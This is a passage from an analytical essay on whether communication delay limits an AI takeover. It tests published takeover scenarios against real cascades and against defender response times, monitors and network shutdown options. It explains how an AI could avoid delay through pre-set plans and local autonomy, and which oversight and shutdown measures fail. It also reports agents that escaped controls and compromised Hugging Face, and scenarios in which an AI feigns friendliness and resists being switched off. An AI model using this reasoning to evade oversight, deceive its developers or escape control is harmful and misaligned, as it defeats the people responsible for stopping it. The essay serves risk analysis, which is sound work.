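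Small solar installations added to the problem. World Game Workshop's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout*, a blog summary, reports that many of their inverters, the devices that connect solar panels to the grid, switched off because of high voltage. Some installations were sensitive to it even when the voltage on the main transmission lines was within acceptable limits. The inverters did not need a message to act alike, because they followed similar rules and measured similar voltages.

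Each local protection device responded quickly to the voltage at its own location, as its designers intended, but had no information about how its disconnection would affect the rest of the grid. A central controller with that information would have had about a minute and a half to act after the first disconnections, and less than half a minute after the first large losses. Signals could have crossed Spain many times in that period, but people would have had very little time to work out what was happening.

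Restoring power took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, 480 and 640 times as long as the cascade. Operators have to restart a grid piece by piece and balance supply and demand at every step.

The blackout shows that failures can spread through physical infrastructure much faster than people can organise a response. It does not show that anyone could steer such a cascade or gain anything from it. A collapse needs no further coordination once it has begun, but an AI that wanted to control a grid would have to keep it running. It would also need electricity for its own computers.

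### One update, 8.5 million computers

The American security company CrowdStrike makes Falcon, software that monitors customers' computers for attacks. Falcon runs deep inside Windows and regularly downloads new instructions. CrowdStrike released one such update at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). An error in the update made Falcon read memory it should not have touched, and Windows crashed.

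CrowdStrike withdrew the update at 05:27, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. In the 78 minutes it was available, the update reached the more than 8.5 million computers that crashed, an average of about 1,800 a second. The Stack's *Fuzzing and staggering CrowdStrike post-mortem suggests testing lessons learned the hard way* explains that CrowdStrike had relied on a program to check the update and had not tried it on working machines before releasing it.

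The crashes soon left airlines unable to organise their crews and passengers, and Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Urgent Communications' *CrowdStrike blames crash on buggy security-content update* reported on 24 July that hospital patients were also affected and that technical teams around the world were still dealing with the consequences.

The correction was available after 78 minutes, but many computers kept crashing before they could download it. CrowdStrike's *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts* gave a manual procedure for repairing them. Somebody often had to go to the computer, start it in a special mode and delete the faulty file. If this took 15 minutes per computer, repairing all 8.5 million by hand would take more than two million hours of work.

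On 25 July, CrowdStrike's chief executive said that more than 97 percent of its Windows installations were working again. By then, recovery had taken six days, over a hundred times as long as the release and withdrawal of the update. The update could reach every computer over the network, but computers that could not stay connected could not be repaired that way.

Communication delay had no practical effect on this failure because the computers did not have to agree on anything or act at the same moment. If the file took an extra 0.2 seconds to reach Sydney, a computer there crashed 0.2 seconds later. One company had permission to change the same software on all of the computers, so a single faulty file could crash them.

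A deliberate delay would have limited the damage. If a company sends an update to one percent of its customers' computers and waits an hour before sending it to the rest, an error like this one stops about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million. After the outage, CrowdStrike promised to test and deploy updates more carefully and to give customers more control over when they receive them.

The outage is evidence of how fast a single message can affect machines that already accept commands from its sender, but it provides little evidence about how hard it would be for an AI to get into that position. Stopping a computer is also much easier than making it do something useful. None of the 8.5 million computers had to adapt to its surroundings or deal with an unexpected obstacle.

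### The Slammer worm

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another, so unlike the CrowdStrike update, it doesn't need a central source once it has started. Slammer, also called Sapphire, appeared at 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) found in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* that the number of infected computers at first doubled every 8.5 seconds. Within ten minutes, the worm had infected more than 90 percent of vulnerable computers. The San Diego Supercomputer Center (SDSC) put the number infected by then at more than 75,000.

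At its initial rate of one doubling every 8.5 seconds, the worm would have needed less than two and a half minutes, or about 16 doublings, to grow from one computer to 75,000. It soon slowed down because its copies used up the available bandwidth, some networks failed under the load, and fewer uninfected computers remained. Message delay hardly mattered, since a 150 ms trip to another continent takes less than 2 percent of the initial doubling time.

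The worm spread quickly because its copies did not need to coordinate. This also made it wasteful, since many copies kept trying to reach computers that others had already infected.

Slammer is a poor guide to how fast an AI could copy itself. The worm was tiny, whereas a one-terabyte model takes about nine times as long to send at 100 gigabits per second as Slammer took to double its infections, and more than 40,000 times as long at 20 megabits per second. The receiving site also needs a server large enough to run the model. The measurements are more than twenty years old, and networks and defences have changed since then. Infecting a computer also does not by itself give anyone control over physical machines.

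### Paying for distance once or every time

How often one action has to wait for another depends on the kind of coordination. Suppose machines on several continents have to make 1,000 decisions, each depending on the one before. At Tiga's 0.3 seconds per commit, the commits alone take five minutes. If the machines can settle all 1,000 decisions in advance, they need only one order to start, which arrives in about 0.15 seconds. If each machine can recognise the right moment from its own measurements, as the solar inverters did, they need no order.

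| Case | Communication needed | Time taken | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database commits between continents | at least one round trip for every commit | about 0.3 s each | 3.8 s after losing a lead server |
| Wide-area damping | new measurements and commands throughout | as long as the swings last | not applicable |
| Iberian blackout | no shared decision; voltage carried the disturbance | about 90 s | 12 to 16 hours |
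| CrowdStrike update | one download per computer | 78 min until withdrawal | most computers within six days |
| Slammer | one successful copy per computer | 10 min to reach over 90 percent | not measured here |

Devices that avoid communication in this way act faster but with less information. The inverters could not take the state of the whole grid into account, and the computers that installed CrowdStrike's update had no way to warn the others. If one had installed it first and the rest had waited for the result, the outage would have been much smaller. Identical AI copies acting on a single order would save the same time and run the same risk, because an error in the order, or in the model they share, would affect all of them at once.

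## Published takeover scenarios tested against the limits

People who write about AI takeovers rarely explain how the machines involved would communicate. But in most of their scenarios, many machines act together within a certain time, which limits how long any messages between them can take. Delay weakens a scenario only if the machines need to exchange messages and signals can't travel fast enough to deliver them in that time.

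### A strike within one second

The fastest published scenario comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s. He imagines an AI that hides its hostile intentions while it raises its chance of success from 90 percent to 99 and then to 99.9999. When it has almost nothing left to gain by waiting, it activates microscopic machines that it has already spread around the world, and everyone dies within the same second. The AI strikes this quickly so that nobody can see the attack coming and respond in a way it didn't foresee. Yudkowsky treats the scenario as a lower bound, because an AI far more intelligent than humans should do at least as well as a plan that a human can think of.

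Communication delay does not hinder this strike, because the machines only have to carry out a pre-set plan. A starting signal takes about 200 ms even on the slow route between New Zealand and South Africa, and machines that start by their own clocks need no signal.

Even if communication delay stretched the strike from one second to ten, it would not help people much, because an organised human response takes minutes at best.

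These figures come from cables and satellite dishes and may not apply to Yudkowsky's machines, which are the size of bacteria. He does not explain how they would receive a signal or keep time, and nobody has built anything like them. This is a good reason to doubt that the machines could exist, but it would apply equally if signals were instantaneous.

Because the strike is so short, the AI could hardly correct anything during it. In the best case, machines on different continents need about 0.45 seconds to adopt a new joint plan, so they could do this twice during the strike, and only if none of them needed extra time to compute. The plan therefore has to be right in advance. If it failed for one person in a million, about 8,000 people would survive. Finding them would take much longer than a second, because the machines would have to search and react.

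Yudkowsky also allows that a young AI might act too early, for instance because it expects its developers to erase it. It would then have to improvise without a finished plan, so it would depend much more on its communications.

### Hidden preparation, then open action

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a more general scenario in *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, divides it into four phases. First, researchers build an AI that helps to improve itself. The AI then takes over most of that work and becomes far more capable. In the third phase, covert preparation, it makes a robust long-term plan, pretends to be friendly and escapes from human control if it needs to. In the fourth, overt implementation, it carries out the plan openly, perhaps starting by killing people to remove opposition. Bostrom suggests that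 weapons already in place could activate at a pre-set time.

Communication delay doesn't limit the first three phases or the opening strike. No step in the preparation has to happen within seconds, and the machines can time the strike by their clocks without exchanging messages. The effect on the rest of the open phase is harder to judge. Delay doesn't matter if the strike removes all opposition. Otherwise, the machines face people who now know about the attack, and the plan will probably need changes, so delay could matter.

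Bostrom's argument also assumes coordination, because he asks what a "singleton" could achieve. The reading group defines a singleton as something internally coordinated and without opponents. An AI made of many distant copies would come close to this only if the copies kept the same parameters and instructions.

Both scenarios also face objections that are unrelated to delay and may be stronger than any based on the speed of light. An AI would need time to manufacture weapons or robots, and it would depend on human industry for electricity and chips until it had replaced that industry. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom the reading group quotes, doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power.

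### When something goes wrong midway

A pre-set plan avoids delay only while events match it. Suppose machines at 1,000 sites on several continents start a plan at noon, each with instructions for the next hour. At ten past twelve, one reaches a river and finds that the bridge has collapsed.

If a machine's instructions include another route, it takes that route without having to inform anyone else. If they don't, but the machine can run a copy of the AI, the copy can work out what to do by itself. Today's models would need about ten seconds to ten minutes for this, with no network delay.

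If the machine was carrying fuel for three others, each of those three needs one message about the bridge. If the whole plan depended on the fuel, all 1,000 machines need a new plan. Sending the messages takes about a second, but the new plan has to be worked out first. At the pace of the language models that Ruan and colleagues tested on competition mathematics, that would take between 24 seconds and 25 minutes.

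| What the surprise affects | What the machines need | Network delay | Thinking time with today's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| One machine, and its instructions cover it | nothing | none | almost none |
| One machine, and its instructions don't cover it | a local decision | none | 10 seconds to 10 minutes |
| A few distant machines | one message to each | 0.15 s | 10 seconds to 10 minutes |
| The whole plan | a new joint plan | about 0.5 to 1.5 s | 24 seconds to 25 minutes |
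| The whole plan, during a partition | a working link | until somebody repairs the link | not the main problem |

Changing the plan also risks leaving some machines following the old one. If each of the 1,000 machines has a one percent chance of missing the new order, about ten will miss it unless the sender repeats it.

The planners could not write separate instructions for every combination of surprises, because twenty events that may or may not happen can combine in more than a million ways. They would rarely need to, since one rule can cover many combinations. A machine that finds a collapsed bridge can follow the rule "take the next bridge" whatever happens elsewhere. Advance planning fails when the right action depends on a distant event that the machine has not heard about.

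A single surprise therefore gives human opponents little time. Communication delay adds about a second, and an AI that thought a thousand times faster than a person would take only 1.5 seconds to do thinking that takes a person 25 minutes. Surprises would help people more if they came in quick succession, if the AI reacted badly, or if they cut the links between the machines.

### Two and a half years of quiet entrenchment

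*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems become much more intelligent than people. In the "race" ending, one of two, the company keeps using a model despite evidence that it is working against its developers. That model designs a successor, Agent-5, which is loyal to it rather than to people.

The company starts using Agent-5 internally in November 2027, as 400,000 copies with a shared memory. By December it could plausibly attempt an open coup, but it decides against this because people could probably still switch it off. Instead it works through ordinary politics, giving excellent advice, trading favours and gradually becoming indispensable to the government. By the end of 2028, factories it directs are producing a million robots a month. In mid-2030, its successor kills most people within hours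 in a biological attack it prepared in secret, and drones hunt down the survivors.

Communication delay doesn't affect this scenario. More than 250 million consecutive message round trips between continents would fit between Agent-5's introduction and the attack. This holds even though Agent-5 thinks fast. In the story, a century passes inside the collective in six months, which makes it about 200 times as fast as human society. A 150 ms message to another continent would therefore seem to take 30 seconds.

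The story requires quick reactions only at the site of the action. Agent-5 directs human workers building factories through phones and augmented-reality glasses, and the workers take longer to follow an instruction than the instruction takes to reach them. The drones would need onboard sensors and control to react quickly enough to hunt people, and nothing in the story requires a distant computer to fly them.

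One serious objection is that two and a half years also give people a long time to notice what is happening. In the story, the AI is persuasive, and people keep trusting it because it is useful and nothing terrible happens. Whether real people would do so depends on politics and on how well they can detect deception, and instantaneous messages would not change the answer.

### Losing control without a plan

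Some writers expect people to lose control without any AI organising it. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, described two ways this could happen in *What failure looks like* (2019). In one, companies and governments use AI to pursue things they can measure, such as profits or reported satisfaction, instead of what people really want, until people can no longer change course. In the other, AI systems that have learned to seek influence behave well while that helps them gain it. Then a shock such as a war or a natural disaster makes some automated systems fail, and their failures cause others, until people can't recover.

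*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025), argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they depend on people's work and support. If AI takes over that work, the dependence weakens, and people could lose their influence even if no AI planned to take it.

Communication delay doesn't limit any of these scenarios, because they don't need deliberate coordination. In the gradual versions, companies and officials respond to competition over years. The cascade of failures resembles the Iberian blackout, which spread without any shared decision. Delay could make such a cascade worse, since late corrections can enlarge a disturbance.

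Defenders of a speed limit could correctly reply that gradual loss of control is not a fast takeover, and that a cascade of failures may leave nobody in control, human or AI. The scenarios still affect how much comfort people should take from delay, because slowness doesn't prevent the harm in them.

### One mind steering every machine

Communication delay most weakens scenarios in which a central AI in one place receives sensor data from machines all over the world and controls their movements from moment to moment. This type of scenario is more familiar from films than from research, and no single text sets it out.

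Using AI on one continent to control robots that overpower people on another requires a fast feedback loop. With a model like the one Black and colleagues tested on robots, the delay would be about 0.4 seconds. A car travelling at 100 km/h covers 11 m in that time, and a robot would react more slowly than the people it was meant to overpower.

Faster thinking would remove only about 0.1 seconds of the delay, because the rest is travel time. Prediction would help more, because people and vehicles can't change their movement instantly. A person accelerating at 5 metres per second squared, roughly as hard as a sprinter, moves only 40 cm in the first 0.4 seconds, which is enough to dodge a robot's grip but not a truck. A very good predictor could therefore do a lot from far away, but it could not respond to anything that happened after its latest measurements.

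The central mind would also need a lot of bandwidth. If a million machines each sent video at 2 megabits per second, about the rate surgeons needed to operate remotely, they would fill twenty links of 100 gigabits per second. This is expensive but possible, so delay is the more serious limit.

Communication delay clearly weakens the scenario in which a single distant AI directly controls every fight. But no competent designer would build such a system, since machines with local autonomy need only occasional instructions from far away. Weakening this scenario therefore does little to make takeover in general less likely.

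### Allies that have to improvise

Delay also affects scenarios in which AI systems have to agree on new plans under pressure. Systems from different companies might form an alliance during a crisis, or a single group of AI systems might keep changing its plan while people fight back. No single text describes either version in detail.

AI agents have already cooperated against human wishes on a small scale. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes agents that escaped their intended controls and together compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI has since overhauled its response system and says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The agents were therefore active for far longer than any network delay.

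An alliance between strangers is harder, because each member has to consider that the others may lie or withdraw. Delay adds to the difficulty, because an ally's silence may mean that it has changed sides or only that its message is late. Copies of one model that trust each other can wait, but an ally that expects betrayal may decide it has to act first.

In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 and its Chinese rival solve the problem of trust by designing a new AI that pursues a compromise between their goals. Each side then gradually replaces its old system with the new one, while monitors check that the other side does the same. If one side cheats when the replacement is 30 percent complete, it has to fight that 30 percent of its own computers as well as its rival. This arrangement requires little goodwill, but replacing the software on a country's computers takes far longer than exchanging messages, so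 systems that had to form an alliance within minutes could not use it.

To adapt to human resistance, a distributed AI would mainly need to make decisions as fast as new problems arose. In the experiments with competition mathematics, a group of models with median speeds needed about two minutes to agree. Such a group would fall steadily further behind if people created a problem requiring a joint decision every minute, but it would have no trouble with one every hour. Few actions by defenders would require a joint decision, though, because each machine could deal with most local resistance by itself.

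The limits partly weaken these scenarios, mostly because of mistrust and thinking time. The best argument against even this conclusion is that future systems could think faster. If they thought a thousand times faster than today's, the two minutes of thinking would shrink to about a tenth of a second. Each agreement would then take around a second, most of it spent on signalling, which is much less time than people need to organise anything.

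### How quickly defenders can act

Defenders face the same communication delays as the machines, and they also have to notice an attack, understand it and decide what to do. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every job running a model on the company's research infrastructure. The system halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job. Sending the command to another continent would take less than half a percent of that time.

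The decision itself can take much longer. Axios reports that when an AI monitor raises an alarm at OpenAI, responders must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. This rule is sensible because responders who are still unsure must pause the activity instead of discussing it further. OpenAI also wants to make shutdown fully automatic for severe problems, which would remove the half hour but could let a false alarm stop valuable work.

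Governments would probably be slower. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes a crisis exercise the research institute ran, in which participants played senior American officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. About a week into the attack, in game time, they learned that AI agents were behind it. The organisers chose this interval, so it doesn't measure how long real investigators would take. RAND reports that finding out who was responsible emerged as a key need for the international response.

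| Defensive step | Time | Round trips between continents in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Halting output after OpenAI decides to stop a job | up to 35 s | about 120 |
| Ruling out a false alarm at OpenAI | up to 30 min | 6,000 |
| Withdrawing CrowdStrike's faulty update | 78 min | about 16,000 |
| Identifying the attackers in RAND's exercise | about a week | 2 million |

The last column shows that communication delay gives little protection to people who have to make a decision before acting. The column overstates what today's models could do in that time, since GPT-6 Astra could write only two or three short answers, one after another, in 35 seconds.

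Early warning matters more than a fast stop. Even slow responders have plenty of time if an alarm comes a day before a breach, but a fast response doesn't help if nobody detects the attack. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring caught 8 of the attacks every time and never caught half of them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, then spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, only some of which have been fixed.

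OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) also describes isolating models during research and monitoring them closely when employees use them. These measures can disrupt the preparation a fast strike depends on, at a stage when an extra half hour rarely matters.

A stop command also works only on computers that carry it out. OpenAI's 35 seconds apply to its own research systems, not to a copy that has escaped to someone else's servers. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) argues that once somebody has trained a dangerous model, restrictions on training matter less and governance has to focus on inference (running the finished model).

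### What cutting the network would block

If an AI had already spread around the world, defenders might try to cut the links between its copies. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), written for RAND, examines this option and two others that the United States might be able to carry out alone and at short notice. One is to damage electronics with nuclear explosions in space, which could harm people more than the AI and look like the start of a nuclear war. The other, still speculative, is to release specialised AI tools to hunt the rogue AI. Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable.

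He considers three ways to shut down the internet. The largest network operators could stop announcing the routes to their networks, which would make most of the internet unreachable. But the government would have to control nearly all of these companies at once, and many are probably outside the United States. A second way is to shut down the root servers of the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the 12 organisations that run them are headquartered in the United States, but computers keep copies of recent answers, so most lookups would fail only after about a day. An AI could also use the numerical addresses directly.

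The third way is to disconnect cables and the exchange points where networks meet. There are more than 1,000 exchange points and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer considers it impossible to disconnect them all quickly enough to be useful, but disabling the busiest exchange points and key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic.

A partial shutdown that cut undersea cables would slow the spread of new AI copies much more than it would hinder existing copies from coordinating. These cables carry more than 99 percent of internet traffic between continents. If defenders cut them and the remaining links gave an AI a hundredth of its previous bandwidth, copying a one-terabyte model would take 22 hours instead of 13 minutes. A one-kilobyte order could still arrive in well under a second if it did not have to queue behind other traffic.

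Only a complete partition would prevent separated groups from agreeing on new plans or directing each other's machines. Even then, machines within each group could continue as before, and machines in different groups that already had a shared plan and working clocks could still carry it out together.

| Scenario | What it mainly demands | Verdict | What a complete partition would do |
|---|---|---|---|
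| Yudkowsky's one-second strike | a pre-set plan | untouched | nothing, if the machines already have the plan and a starting time |
| Bostrom's hidden preparation and open action | a pre-set plan, perhaps with later changes | untouched at the start | hinder preparation and later changes |
| Race ending of *AI 2027* | slow agreement, then a prepared attack | untouched | disrupt the early stages, if people were willing to do it |
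| Gradual loss of control | no deliberate coordination | untouched | interrupt it at great economic cost |
| Cascade of automation failures | no deliberate coordination | untouched | stop some failures from spreading and cause others |
| One mind steering every machine | fast feedback over long distances | weakened | end control beyond the cut |
| Improvised alliance or repeated changes of plan | repeated agreement | partly weakened | prevent new agreements across the cut |

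A shutdown would be most useful against an AI that had begun to spread but had not finished preparing. It would come far too late to stop a one-second strike, and in *AI 2027* the people who could order a shutdown trust the AI until the end.

Shutting down the internet would also seriously harm people, because hospitals, banks, armies and power companies all use it. Vermeer points out that a shutdown would contain the AI without destroying it. People would have to organise the rest of the fight without the internet. If the AI had a finished plan and they had none, the shutdown could hurt them more than the AI. Vermeer therefore urges governments to coordinate and plan before a crisis.

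Defenders can also use pre-set plans that do not depend on a message getting through. OpenAI's Control Room stops model output without a command if the system itself fails. In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed AI chips that run only with a valid licence. If the licences expired every few days, chips cut off by a partition would eventually stop by themselves. According to Axios, the think tank warns that today's versions of the technology would need better protection against tampering, and that countries would have to coordinate to put it in every advanced AI chip.
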